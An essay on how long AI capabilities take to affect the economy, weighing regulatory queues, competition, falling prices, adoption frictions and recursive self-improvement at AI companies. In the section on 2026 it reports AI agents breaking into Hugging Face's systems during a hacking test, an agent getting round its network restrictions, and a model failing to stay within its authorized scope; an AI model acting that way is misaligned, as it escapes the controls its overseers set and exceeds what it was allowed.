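Queues are the third way that regulation can affect the lag. Suppose a regulator can review 300 products a year, and AI will generate 2,500 applications between 2030 and 2040. At 250 a year there is no queue, and the last product is approved in 2040. If progress is twice as fast, the same applications arrive by 2035, at 500 a year. The regulator doesn't finish reviewing them until the spring of 2038, so the last product is ready five years earlier but approved less than two years earlier. Pass-through is about 33%, even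 though the rules and the length of each review haven't changed.

So far the FDA has kept up with a much larger increase. It authorized an average of 1.8 AI devices a year from 1995 to 2014 and 331 in 2025. But 1,376 of the 1,430 devices it had authorized by then, or 96%, went through 510(k), its streamlined process for products similar to ones already on sale. Its record is therefore a good guide to how it would handle thousands more assistive tools, but a much weaker guide to how it would handle many applications for software that replaces a doctor's judgement, since each review would take longer and have fewer precedents.

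### Would competition hurry the regulators?

People who expect AI to have an early impact often reply that no country can regulate it for long without falling behind countries that don't. In the 2021 discussion of Barnett's post, the main advocate of this view imagined that China restricted AI while Australia allowed it. Australia would use AI to mine where people can't safely work and to build factories that build more factories. Within five to ten years its industry would outproduce China's, so China would have to relax its rules or stop being a great power.

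The critic, who had offered nuclear power as a counterexample, argued that regulators don't respond to these incentives because the costs of overregulation fall on the companies they regulate. The advocate pointed out that even China, with different rules, paused new nuclear projects after 2016. The critic thought the pause could equally reflect public fear after the 2011 Fukushima accident. China has since started building new plants again, which suggests a delay of a few years rather than a permanent barrier.

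Nuclear power is a fair counterexample to the claim that competition always overcomes regulation, but it is a weaker guide to how long governments would resist AI. Cheaper electricity lowers one cost, while AI that could do most work would affect nearly all costs. The imagined Australian boom assumes that the machinery for exponential growth is already available, so it provides little evidence of how regulators would behave before anyone has seen such growth.

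Pressure from competitors also depends on whether customers can go elsewhere. The EU has cleared Oxipit's software to read chest X-rays autonomously, Medical Brief reports, but in the United States a licensed physician must still approve AI findings and bears the liability. American hospitals lose few patients to Europe over this. Some hospital managers would like the rules to change. The head of New York City's public hospitals, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, but he wants to lower costs and has no foreign rival to point to. The pressure should be stronger in software, manufacturing and other industries that sell abroad.

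The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules is a recent test, with a mixed result. Competitiveness was one of the stated aims of the delay. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports that American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns. The companies got more time and some lighter paperwork, but the main duties remain. The same law also banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

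Where competition works, it should help keep the lag constant. The pressure starts when a rival deploys AI and others see the results, which happens earlier if the capability arrives earlier. But competition between governments can't do much about private barriers. If a hospital's insurer excludes AI diagnoses, a permissive regulator doesn't help the hospital unless someone else accepts the risk. The maker of IDx-DR does this by covering clinics that follow the instructions on its label.

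Surveys of doctors also suggest that regulation is only part of the delay. In *Global perspectives of ophthalmologists on artificial intelligence adoption in clinical practice*, 7.2% of the eye specialists surveyed used AI regularly. About a fifth named lack of knowledge or training as a barrier, 16.5% named cost, and 10.3% named lack of regulatory approval. The survey probably misses much of the use of tools like IDx-DR, which are meant to let clinics screen patients without a specialist.

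### Counting difficulty twice

A forecaster can easily count a task's difficulty twice. Suppose she expects AI to match doctors on test images in 2030, to make too many mistakes in real hospitals until 2036, and then to need four years for approval and training. The impact comes in 2040, after a four-year lag from the capability date of 2036. If she has also read that hospitals take ten years to adopt what works on tests, and adds those ten years to 2036, she gets 2046. She has counted the six years of unreliability in both the capability date and the lag.

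Where she starts counting the lag also affects how she should respond to news of faster AI progress. Faster progress may shorten the six years of unreliability but leave the four years of approval and training unchanged. If the mistakes come from weak models, better models will shorten the unreliable period. If they come from a shortage of scans from other hospitals, it will shrink only as fast as hospitals share them. A forecaster who attributes all ten years to slow adoption is likely to assume that faster progress won't shorten any of them.

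Published estimates rarely separate development from testing. CNN, for example, gives around eight years for an AI tool to get through the FDA, but that figure covers both. Adding eight years to a capability date would therefore count development twice.

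## Does faster progress itself lengthen or shorten the lag?

Faster AI progress lengthens a regulator's queue because more products arrive at once. Some people think something similar happens across the whole economy, so the lag grows as progress speeds up. Others think capable AI removes the obstacles to its own use, so the lag shrinks. Pass-through is below 100% on the first view and 100% or more on the second.

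Leicht argues for the first view. He thinks AI may be homeostatic, meaning that it corrects its own extremes, as a body does by sweating when it gets hot. In his account, the faster companies develop and deploy AI, the more resistance they meet, and the resistance then slows them down. He says this resistance comes from strain inside AI companies, competition for computing power, and public backlash.

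### Where the resistance comes from

When OpenAI's image generator became a sudden hit, the company had to put a lot of its resources into meeting demand. A business like that needs people for reliability, marketing and legal work, and managers for them. Leicht thinks such companies gradually lose their ability to invent, and gives Google in the 2020s as an example. On the timetable of *AI 2027*, OpenAI would have to grow from a start-up into a world-defining company in less than two years. He doubts that smaller, more inventive rivals would take over, because the leaders already have contracts for the scarce chips. He considers this the weakest of the three effects.

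Even if he is right about this strain, it doesn't lengthen the deployment lag. It arises because the company is working hard on deployment, and research suffers, so the next model's capabilities arrive later.

Computing power works in much the same way. Companies need chips both to develop new models and to run existing ones for customers. New chip factories and power supplies take years to build, so decisions made now largely fix how many chips will exist in two years. Suppose a company splits its chips equally between research and customers. If a better model raises customer demand by half, serving everyone takes 75% of the chips and leaves research with half of what it had. The company could instead turn customers away to keep chips for research, but that would slow deployment of the current model.

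Leicht doubts that a government racing against China would order companies to put research first, because its army would immediately want any AI good enough to make the government intervene.

Public backlash is the only one of the three that directly lengthens the lag. Leicht compares weaving, where machines took over suddenly and displaced craftsmen rose up violently, with farming, which mechanized slowly enough for people to move to the cities and find other work. He expects faster AI progress to frighten more people, and politicians to exploit that fear. Suppose AI that can do most office work arrives in 2030 instead of 2035, and the sudden arrival leads to a four-year fight over rules for using it, where a gradual one would have led to a two-year fight. Deployment then comes three years earlier instead of five, so pass-through is 60%.

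The comparison covers only two historical cases. It is decent evidence that sudden change makes people angrier, but much weaker evidence that their anger adds years to the lag. The uprisings didn't keep power looms out of the mills, and Leicht doesn't estimate how long they delayed the looms.

### Does friction cancel the gain or reduce it?

Leicht offers a principle from physics, Amontons' first law, under which friction is proportional to load. He declines to say how many years forecasters should add.

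Taken literally, that law wouldn't hold AI progress back to a steady pace. If friction always absorbs half of the push behind AI progress, doubling the push still doubles the speed, and a capability that was twenty years away arrives in ten. For the pace to regulate itself, friction has to grow faster than speed does, as air resistance does for a car. Suppose friction absorbs half of the push at today's pace and grows with the square of the speed. If today's speed is 1, today's friction is 1 and the push is 2. Doubling the push gives

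4 = speed + speed²

so the speed rises to about 1.56. The capability then arrives in a little under 13 years. Friction has reduced a ten-year gain to about seven, and it has done so before the deployment lag begins.

In a model like this, friction exists only because progress is faster, so it can't cancel the whole gain unless there is a hard limit behind it, such as a fixed supply of chips. Leicht's argument is therefore a good reason to expect less than the full gain from faster AI progress, but it doesn't support the claim that the speed of progress is irrelevant.

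### Leicht's own ways out

Leicht lists four ways in which AI might escape these limits, and thinks none of them especially likely.

One possibility is that AI speeds up AI research so much that friction no longer matters. He doubts this because many companies already employ plenty of good engineers without making major advances, and past breakthroughs have mostly been new ways to use more chips. He concedes that readers who expect an explosion in AI's research ability won't find his model persuasive.

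Another possibility is that AI companies stop releasing products and concentrate on research, which would let them avoid both dealing with customers and facing a backlash. Leicht replies that they need ever larger investments, and that investors will want proof that the technology works in the real world. This is probably right while companies depend on outside money, though such proof would matter less to a government with a military reason to pay.

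New products can also bypass the institutions that might have resisted them. People who wanted pictures began making them with AI, and graphic designers had no say. But Leicht thinks this works only where little is at stake. When money or health is involved, people want someone they trust to stand behind the result, and building that trust takes time.

He takes most seriously the possibility that AI will ease the bottlenecks, by improving chip manufacturing or by helping governments manage the disruption. He notes that earlier technologies did both, as when telecommunications increased what governments could do. He thinks this is possible but hard and perhaps slow, and says that if he is wrong, this is a likely reason.

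### What happened in 2026

Using AI got cheaper in 2026, although it should get more expensive as models improve and demand grows if chips are as scarce as Leicht expects. According to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, the price American businesses paid for a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) fell about 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September (Fortune, 2026).

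Leicht also argued that greater efficiency wouldn't relieve the shortage, because customers with important work would always pay for the best model. In Ramp's data, the share of use going to the most advanced models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. That doesn't settle the matter, because March was a peak, so prices had been higher than usual, and part of the fall may come from businesses choosing cheaper models, perhaps because the best ones cost too much. Armies and banks may also behave differently from the average Ramp customer.

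Chip supply may soon be less of a problem. In October 2026 Epoch AI argued that the computing power companies are building could support more AI agents than the US has workers, and asked whether there would be work for them. If there isn't, the obstacle is finding uses for AI, which is part of the deployment lag.

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company that slowed down. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent got round its network restrictions, it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed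 within its authorized scope in internal tests.

The pauses in training delayed capability. The shelved model already existed, but it acted outside its instructions, so it wasn't yet capable of work that depends on following them reliably. On this reading, none of these events lengthened the lag.

They fit Leicht's general picture, in which rapid progress causes a slowdown, but they don't fit his three mechanisms very well, because OpenAI stopped when it lost control of its own systems in tests, before any public backlash to the models concerned. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A two-week pause removes about 4% of a one-year lead, but a pause lasting until new safeguards exist could remove much more.

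Political events have mostly gone against Leicht so far. He thought the US administration would be extremely likely to crack down on AI that disrupted people's jobs, because its appeal rests on jobs. In September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for a more measured pace, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. That is closer to *AI 2027*, in which the president ignores pleas to regulate, than to Leicht's prediction. But Leicht was predicting what would happen once AI severely disrupts people's lives, and it hasn't done so yet. If AI put a large share of office workers out of work within a year or two and governments still let companies deploy it freely, his argument about backlash would be hard to defend.

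### Would firms hire a capable AI at once?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks people blame slow adoption for what are really failures of the technology. The best-known version of this argument, that "diffusion is cope" (a comforting excuse), appears in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, his February 2026 interview with the head of Anthropic.

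Patel compares AI with a new employee. New hires take months to learn the job and may turn out to be bad at it, but employers still pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages because people are useful. An AI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies could share what they know. A firm that had checked one copy could add as many as it liked without worrying about their quality. So if AI could do the work, firms would adopt it faster than they hire people. They haven't, and Patel concludes that it can't do the work yet.

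His evidence comes from his own business, where he has spent years trying to build AI tools for simple jobs, such as picking the best clips from an interview transcript. He rates the models' work on such jobs at about seven out of ten, but he still employs people because he can't train the models over months as he would a human editor.

If Patel is right, the lag for a fully capable AI worker is very short, perhaps shorter than the time it takes to hire someone. Faster progress then has hardly any lag to lengthen or shorten, and pass-through is close to 100%. But Patel doesn't necessarily expect the economy to change early, because he places most of the wait before the capability date and doubts that good test scores show that date is near. Someone who accepts his argument should therefore be more sceptical of step 2 of the case for early impact and less worried about step 4.

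Amodei replied that adoption is quick, "but not infinitely fast". For example, he said, a developer can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and start using it almost at once, but start-ups adopt such a product many months before a large food company does. The large company's lawyers have to approve it, its security staff have to check it, and someone has to set it up for everyone. Its leaders have to convince themselves that spending, say, $50 million makes sense, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. Firms also have to change security permissions and rewrite old software, which he said AI can do, though someone has to tell it to.

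The comparison with hiring leaves out the work a firm has to do before it can use AI. A firm that hires an accountant already has a contract for accountants, an insurance policy that covers them, and a manager who knows what to do when they make a mistake. For an AI accountant, it has to put all of these in place, though only once.

Patel and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Patel is mostly talking about an AI that could replace an employee, and Amodei about a tool that employees use. Amodei agreed that an AI that could replace an employee doesn't exist yet, and said that if it did, everyone in Washington would know. So neither thinks slow adoption is the main reason AI hasn't already transformed the economy.

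Amodei's account of customers rushing to buy his company's product deserves some caution because he is selling it, but the revenue is harder to dismiss. By his figures, Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 and $10 billion in 2025, then by a few billion more in January 2026. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat, but that a far more capable AI might still multiply revenue by three to five, or perhaps ten, each year.

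Those rates imply a lag, because revenue starting from $10 billion a year would take two years to reach $1 trillion if it grew tenfold annually, almost three if it grew fivefold, and a little over four if it tripled. Amodei guessed that trillions in revenue would come one or two years after AI becomes as capable as a "country of geniuses", and at the very most five.

A lag this short can cancel only a few years of faster progress. Suppose it always lies between one and five years. If a capability arrives ten years early, at worst the lag grows from one year to five, and the economy still benefits six years early. If the capability arrives only two years early, the same change would more than cancel the gain.

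Amodei's reasons for delay mostly suggest a constant lag, and so a pass-through of about 100%. A legal review, for example, would take about as long in 2030 as in 2035. He did mention that some large firms were taking shortcuts in their purchasing because Claude Code was so useful. These shortcuts shorten the lag, but they don't raise pass-through above 100%, because firms would take the same shortcuts for an equally good product that came five years later.

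It would count against Patel's view if managers who couldn't tell an AI's work from an employee's, and knew the AI was cheaper, still went years without using it. It would count against Amodei's if large companies fell more months behind start-ups in adopting AI as new products came out faster, because their purchasing departments couldn't keep up. The lag would then be growing with the speed of progress. Nobody has collected either kind of evidence in this form.

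Amodei also described how the lag could affect capability. Anthropic has to order data centres one or two years before it needs them. If it bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue at the end of 2027 and earned only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He is fairly sure when the technology will arrive but unsure how fast customers will pay for it, so he buys less computing power than he otherwise would. Uncertainty about the length of the lag therefore slows AI development, however long the lag turns out to be. The effect would be smaller for a company with enough money to survive a wrong guess.

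### Can a better model skip the work?

A firm may spend years fitting today's AI into its work before an AI arrives that doesn't need fitting in. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, calls this a "sonic boom" effect. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the models of the next few years to require a lot of tedious work, such as redesigning procedures and building software around them. He then expects a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company as a new employee would, reads its messages, uses its software and completes projects that take weeks. Firms might still be adapting to the earlier models by then, so much of the economic value would come in a jump.

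Suppose firms need ten years to reorganize around an AI that arrives in 2026, so its effect would come in 2036. If a drop-in worker arrives in 2034 and takes a year to deploy, the effect comes in 2035 instead. If faster progress brings the drop-in worker in 2029, the effect comes in 2030, even though firms would still need ten years to reorganize around the 2026 model.

| | Drop-in worker in 2034 | Drop-in worker in 2029 |
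|---|---|---|
| Effect if firms rely on the 2026 model | 2036 | 2036 |
| Effect if firms rely on the drop-in worker | 2035 | 2030 |
| Earlier of the two | 2035 | 2030 |

If the drop-in worker arrives five years earlier, its effect also comes five years earlier, a pass-through of 100%. The lag measured from the 2026 model shrinks from nine years to four because firms stop waiting for that model and use the drop-in worker instead, not because adoption has become easier.

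The conclusion depends on whether the drop-in worker is as easy to deploy as Aschenbrenner thinks. Patel's comparison with hiring supports him, but Amodei's list of approvals doesn't, since an AI with access to all of a company's files would probably need a longer security review than a chatbot. Aschenbrenner concedes that robotics may take longer, and that regulation or social choices could slow AI in medicine and law. The test will be whether firms that adapted early get much more from later models than firms that didn't, which would mean the work of adapting couldn't be skipped.

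Expecting a better model can also delay the use of the current one. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone should adopt an AI service now if a cheaper and more capable one is only weeks or months away. This is a weak reason to put off a monthly subscription, because the customer can switch later, but a stronger one when the firm has to spend money it can't recover.

Suppose a firm could spend $3 million fitting today's AI into its work and save $1 million a year, so the project would pay for itself in three years. If a drop-in AI worker that makes the project worthless is five years away, the firm should go ahead and will come out $2 million better off. If faster progress means the drop-in worker is only two years away, the firm should wait. In this example, faster progress lengthens the lag for today's AI, delaying the firm's first savings by two years, but brings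 full automation forward by three years.

Waiting for a better model might be one reason why firms seem slow to use AI during a period of rapid progress. It is hard to know how many are really waiting, because this is also a respectable excuse for firms that haven't got round to using AI. Much of the work of adopting AI, such as writing down procedures and deciding who may see which files, also stays useful when the next model arrives.

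### Does partial automation speed things up?

An AI that can do some of the work may help produce an AI that can do the rest. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modeled this process, in which AI that does part of the research speeds up research and so leads to better AI. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

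Davidson's model assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is wrong to present it as a formal version of the claim that AI speeds up its own adoption. The feedback in the model makes capabilities arrive sooner, and each one then takes effect immediately. Davidson assumed 100% pass-through, so the model provides no evidence about the actual figure.

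The assumption makes a large difference to the results. In the model's median case, the world economy is doubling every 8.4 years five years before AI can do every cognitive task, and every 2.4 years two years before. With a three-year deployment lag, firms at the later date would still be using AI from the earlier one, so growth would be closer to the slower rate. A lag would probably also weaken the feedback, though less if AI companies use new models in their own research first.

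Davidson's estimate of three years between AI that does 20% of tasks and AI that does all of them can still be compared with the lag. If firms need five years to adapt to AI that does 20% of tasks, AI that does all of them will arrive two years before they finish, which is the situation Aschenbrenner describes. If AI came to do much of the research at the leading companies but their models improved no faster than before, that would be evidence against both the feedback and the three-year estimate.

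### How much do falling prices help?

AI is useful only when it costs less than the alternative, and its price has been falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. By their measure, it fell four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as that of electricity in the century to 1973.

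One of their examples is a test of doctoral-level science questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. They also point out that much of the progress on advanced tests has relied on more expensive models, so the best AI may not be getting cheaper. The prices Ramp's customers paid fell by 41% in about six months, or roughly threefold a year. Businesses seem to spend part of the saving on better models, as people do when computers get cheaper.

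Falling prices shorten the wait between the first model that can do a task and the capability date, because that date requires an affordable price.

| Yearly fall in price | Task is 10 times too expensive | Task is 100 times too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 11 months | 22 months |
| 5-fold (the low end for Gundlach and colleagues) | 17 months | 34 months |
| 3-fold (prices that Ramp's customers paid) | 25 months | 50 months |

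Prices may fall faster than this in the early months. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new, and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

The lag for electricity in factories is usually given as forty years, but perhaps half of that passed before large factories could afford electric power. Falling prices may remove most of the wait for affordable AI, but firms will still need time to reorganize, as factory owners did.

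Once AI is affordable, further price cuts matter less. Suppose a task costs $10 with AI, of which $5 pays for the AI and $5 for a person to check the result. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI brings the total down to $5.38, and after that, even free AI would save only another 38 cents. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly objected that the cost of completed work includes retries and human approval, and probably falls much more slowly than the cost of a test answer. Another asked how much of the fall in AI prices came from investors subsidizing AI companies' losses. Any part that did could reverse.

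Low prices therefore imply a pass-through of around 100%, because they bring the capability date closer and leave the later part of the lag roughly unchanged. Pass-through could be somewhat higher if very cheap AI persuaded firms to reorganize sooner, but price doesn't hold up legal reviews. The clearest evidence that price doesn't drive adoption would be tasks that firms still pay people to do by hand even though AI has done them well for almost nothing for several years.

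## Must transformation wait for deployment across the economy?

Researchers at a company that develops an AI model can start using it as soon as training ends, without waiting for a hospital board or a food company's lawyers to approve it. If AI could transform the world mainly by speeding up research inside a few such companies (the research route), the lag that matters might last only weeks. On the broad route, most of AI's effect comes from doing ordinary work in offices, shops and warehouses, so a transformation has to wait until many sectors have adopted it.

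### The research route

1. AI becomes good at the work of developing AI. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of this work is software engineering, such as making complex programs more efficient and building and testing experiments.
2. The company that owns the AI sets many copies of it to work on the next model.
3. The next model arrives sooner and does more of the research, so the one after that arrives sooner still. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.
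4. After several rounds, AI outperforms people at most intellectual work, although most firms outside the company have changed very little.
5. The new AI then changes the world, for example by solving scientific problems or by giving enormous power to whoever controls it.

Only the last step depends on deployment outside the company. The earlier steps depend on how soon a company starts using its own models, which seems to be very soon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. By the end of October, staff were already describing how much its most capable internal model helped them. They had probably waited a few weeks to use it, and at most a few months.

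Suppose AI can do this research five years earlier than expected. If the company's lag grows from two months to four because it has to build stricter safeguards, pass-through is 97%. If the lag grows to a year, pass-through is still 83%.

### What the companies measure

AI has begun to help with its own development. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, argues that AI already automates a major component of the work, because most of the people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and most of the published figures also come from AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several of these figures, and the table adds a later poll of Anthropic's staff.

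| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity, spring 2026 | About 4-fold |
| Anthropic | The same, for the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12-fold |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | Up about 8-fold |
| Anthropic | How often AI made better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, 50% for 2025 models |
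| OpenAI | Share of research computing that its internal coding AI uses | Up 100-fold in six months |

None of these figures measures how much research AI does by itself. More lines of code may just mean longer code. OpenAI's figure measures the inputs to research, not its results. The coding AI's share of research computing rose a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less and could still be modest.

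The productivity estimates are the least reliable. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed the questions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the October answers, which came from informal polls in a workplace chat program, very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

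The second problem remains even if the employees are right. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. People spend six weeks designing it and writing the code, and computers spend four running the experiments. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their part takes half a week and the whole project takes four and a half weeks, so research is only 2.2 times as fast.

### An outside estimate

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 times or 3 times.

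Their main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

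METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

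If the doubled pace lasted for three years from October 2025, Anthropic would reach by October 2028 what it would otherwise have reached in October 2031. A 2025 survey suggests that most forecasters did not expect dramatic acceleration so soon. Experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, though that is a different measure and a larger jump than a doubling.

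Outsiders may also notice the acceleration late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The evidence for a lasting change comes largely from models that nobody outside Anthropic can use.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic has set its own line at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public August report, the company said it hadn't reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe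 from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

All of this concerns AI that helps researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, accepted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate AI research, but that it would claim otherwise.

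AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports an independent test that supports this. AI agents worked on questions that human researchers had already studied, and those researchers rejected the agents' papers. The agents lacked judgement. Two case studies are too few to show how often agents would fail, but they cover a part of research that benchmarks mostly miss. Epoch AI's example of such work is coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear standard for success.

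### Can the loop sustain itself?

AI could speed up its own development for a while without starting a lasting acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, asks whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding people and chips. In simplified form, the calculation follows one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index around the loop:

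1. The better model makes research more productive, by some percentage that the calculation has to estimate.
2. Each 1% of extra research effort makes AI methods about 1% more efficient. The paper assumes this because both have roughly tripled each year.
3. Each 1% of extra efficiency raises the next model's score by about 0.065 points.

The loop sustains itself only if the last step yields at least one point, which requires research productivity to rise by about 15% for each point on the index (1 ÷ 0.065).

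Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%. One extra point would then yield a little under 0.6 of a point in the next round, about a third of a point in the round after that, and so on, for a total of between two and two and a half points, including the first. At this strength, the loop more than doubles the effect of an outside push, such as a bigger computing budget, but without one its gains shrink each round.

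*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the fourfold gain as very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker. But the gain per point has probably been rising. Anthropic's staff reported twice as much productivity from the best internal model in October as from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% a point, productivity doubles in five points, so if the newer model is less than five points better, the loop would be above the threshold according to the polls. The polls are weak evidence, so this mainly shows how close the question might be.

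In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham's figures, less than a doubling would be enough. Both think the loop is too weak to sustain itself today, but a forecaster who trusts Naam's estimate has much less reason to expect that to change soon.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not help the wider economy much. The loop needs only what the paper calls narrow ability, at tasks such as making code run faster, where a computer can easily check the result. The economy also includes work that is harder to check, like managing a warehouse or calming an angry client. AI could become far better at developing AI without improving any faster at this other work. Step 4 of the research route would then fail, even though the first three succeeded.

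### Experiments and chips

Inside an AI company, long delays are more likely to come from equipment than from regulators or customers. In the ten-week project, the experiments would still take four weeks even if the AI were infinitely fast. By one estimate, only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments.

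New methods may also be useless without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case, in which ability equals the amount of computing multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, the amount of computing and the quality of the methods. If both are 10, ability is 100, and making the methods a hundred times better doesn't raise it until the company gets more chips.

Suppose a company expects AI to be able to run its research in 2033 and plans to have enough chips by then. The AI arrives in 2028, when the company has only a tenth of the computing power the experiments require. If the company's computing power grows as fast as the world's stock of AI computing power, about 3.3-fold a year, it has enough after about two years, in 2030. The research then speeds up three years early instead of five, a pass-through of 60%, even though the company's staff started using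 the AI within weeks.

METR found no evidence that Anthropic would run seriously short of chips, data or new ideas over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the visit. Local politics may matter more in the longer run, since at least 20 American data-centre projects collapsed in the first three months of 2026 after residents opposed them.

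### The broad route

Ege Erdil, who wrote Epoch AI's case for a median of twenty years to the full automation of remote work, thinks shortages like these will stop the research route from getting far. In his view:

1. Automating AI research is about as hard as automating remote work in general, because a researcher's job is full of messy details that have little to do with writing code.
2. Automated researchers would soon run short of chips for experiments and of data from the real world.
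3. Supplying enough of both would take a much larger economy.
4. The economy will grow that much only after AI has automated a large part of ordinary work.

If so, fast AI progress is partly a result of broad deployment, and slow adoption delays later capabilities as well as the effects of existing ones. Erdil doesn't consider his objections to the research route very strong. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in AI methods speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles.

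He bases his twenty-year estimate on wages. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home, and he estimates the world total at roughly $20 trillion. He takes that as the revenue the AI industry would need if it did all this work, and uses Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, to judge how quickly revenue might reach that level. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, so reaching $20 trillion from there would take between seven and eight doublings.

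At about one doubling a year, that takes seven or eight years. But Nvidia's annualized revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter since early 2023, and at that rate it would take around 250 years, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic. He prefers a path in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, seven doublings take about 25 years, slightly longer than his median.

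Erdil reaches a similar date by looking at computing power. He expects AI to need about as much computing power as a human brain, at least at first, because its advantage over people shrinks on harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. He estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips matched only about four million human brains at the end of 2024. He calculates that in twenty years, spending $10 trillion a year could buy ten times the computing power of all human brains.

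That date also depends on growth slowing. If AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would match all human brains combined by about 2031. Revenue growth hadn't obviously slowed by the spring of 2026. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold in the first quarter. Some of that growth may have come at OpenAI's expense, and a single quarter is a poor basis for a twenty-year forecast. Still, Erdil put the chance of his faster path, in which remote work is automated within ten years, at around 30%, and the evidence since then has made it look more likely.

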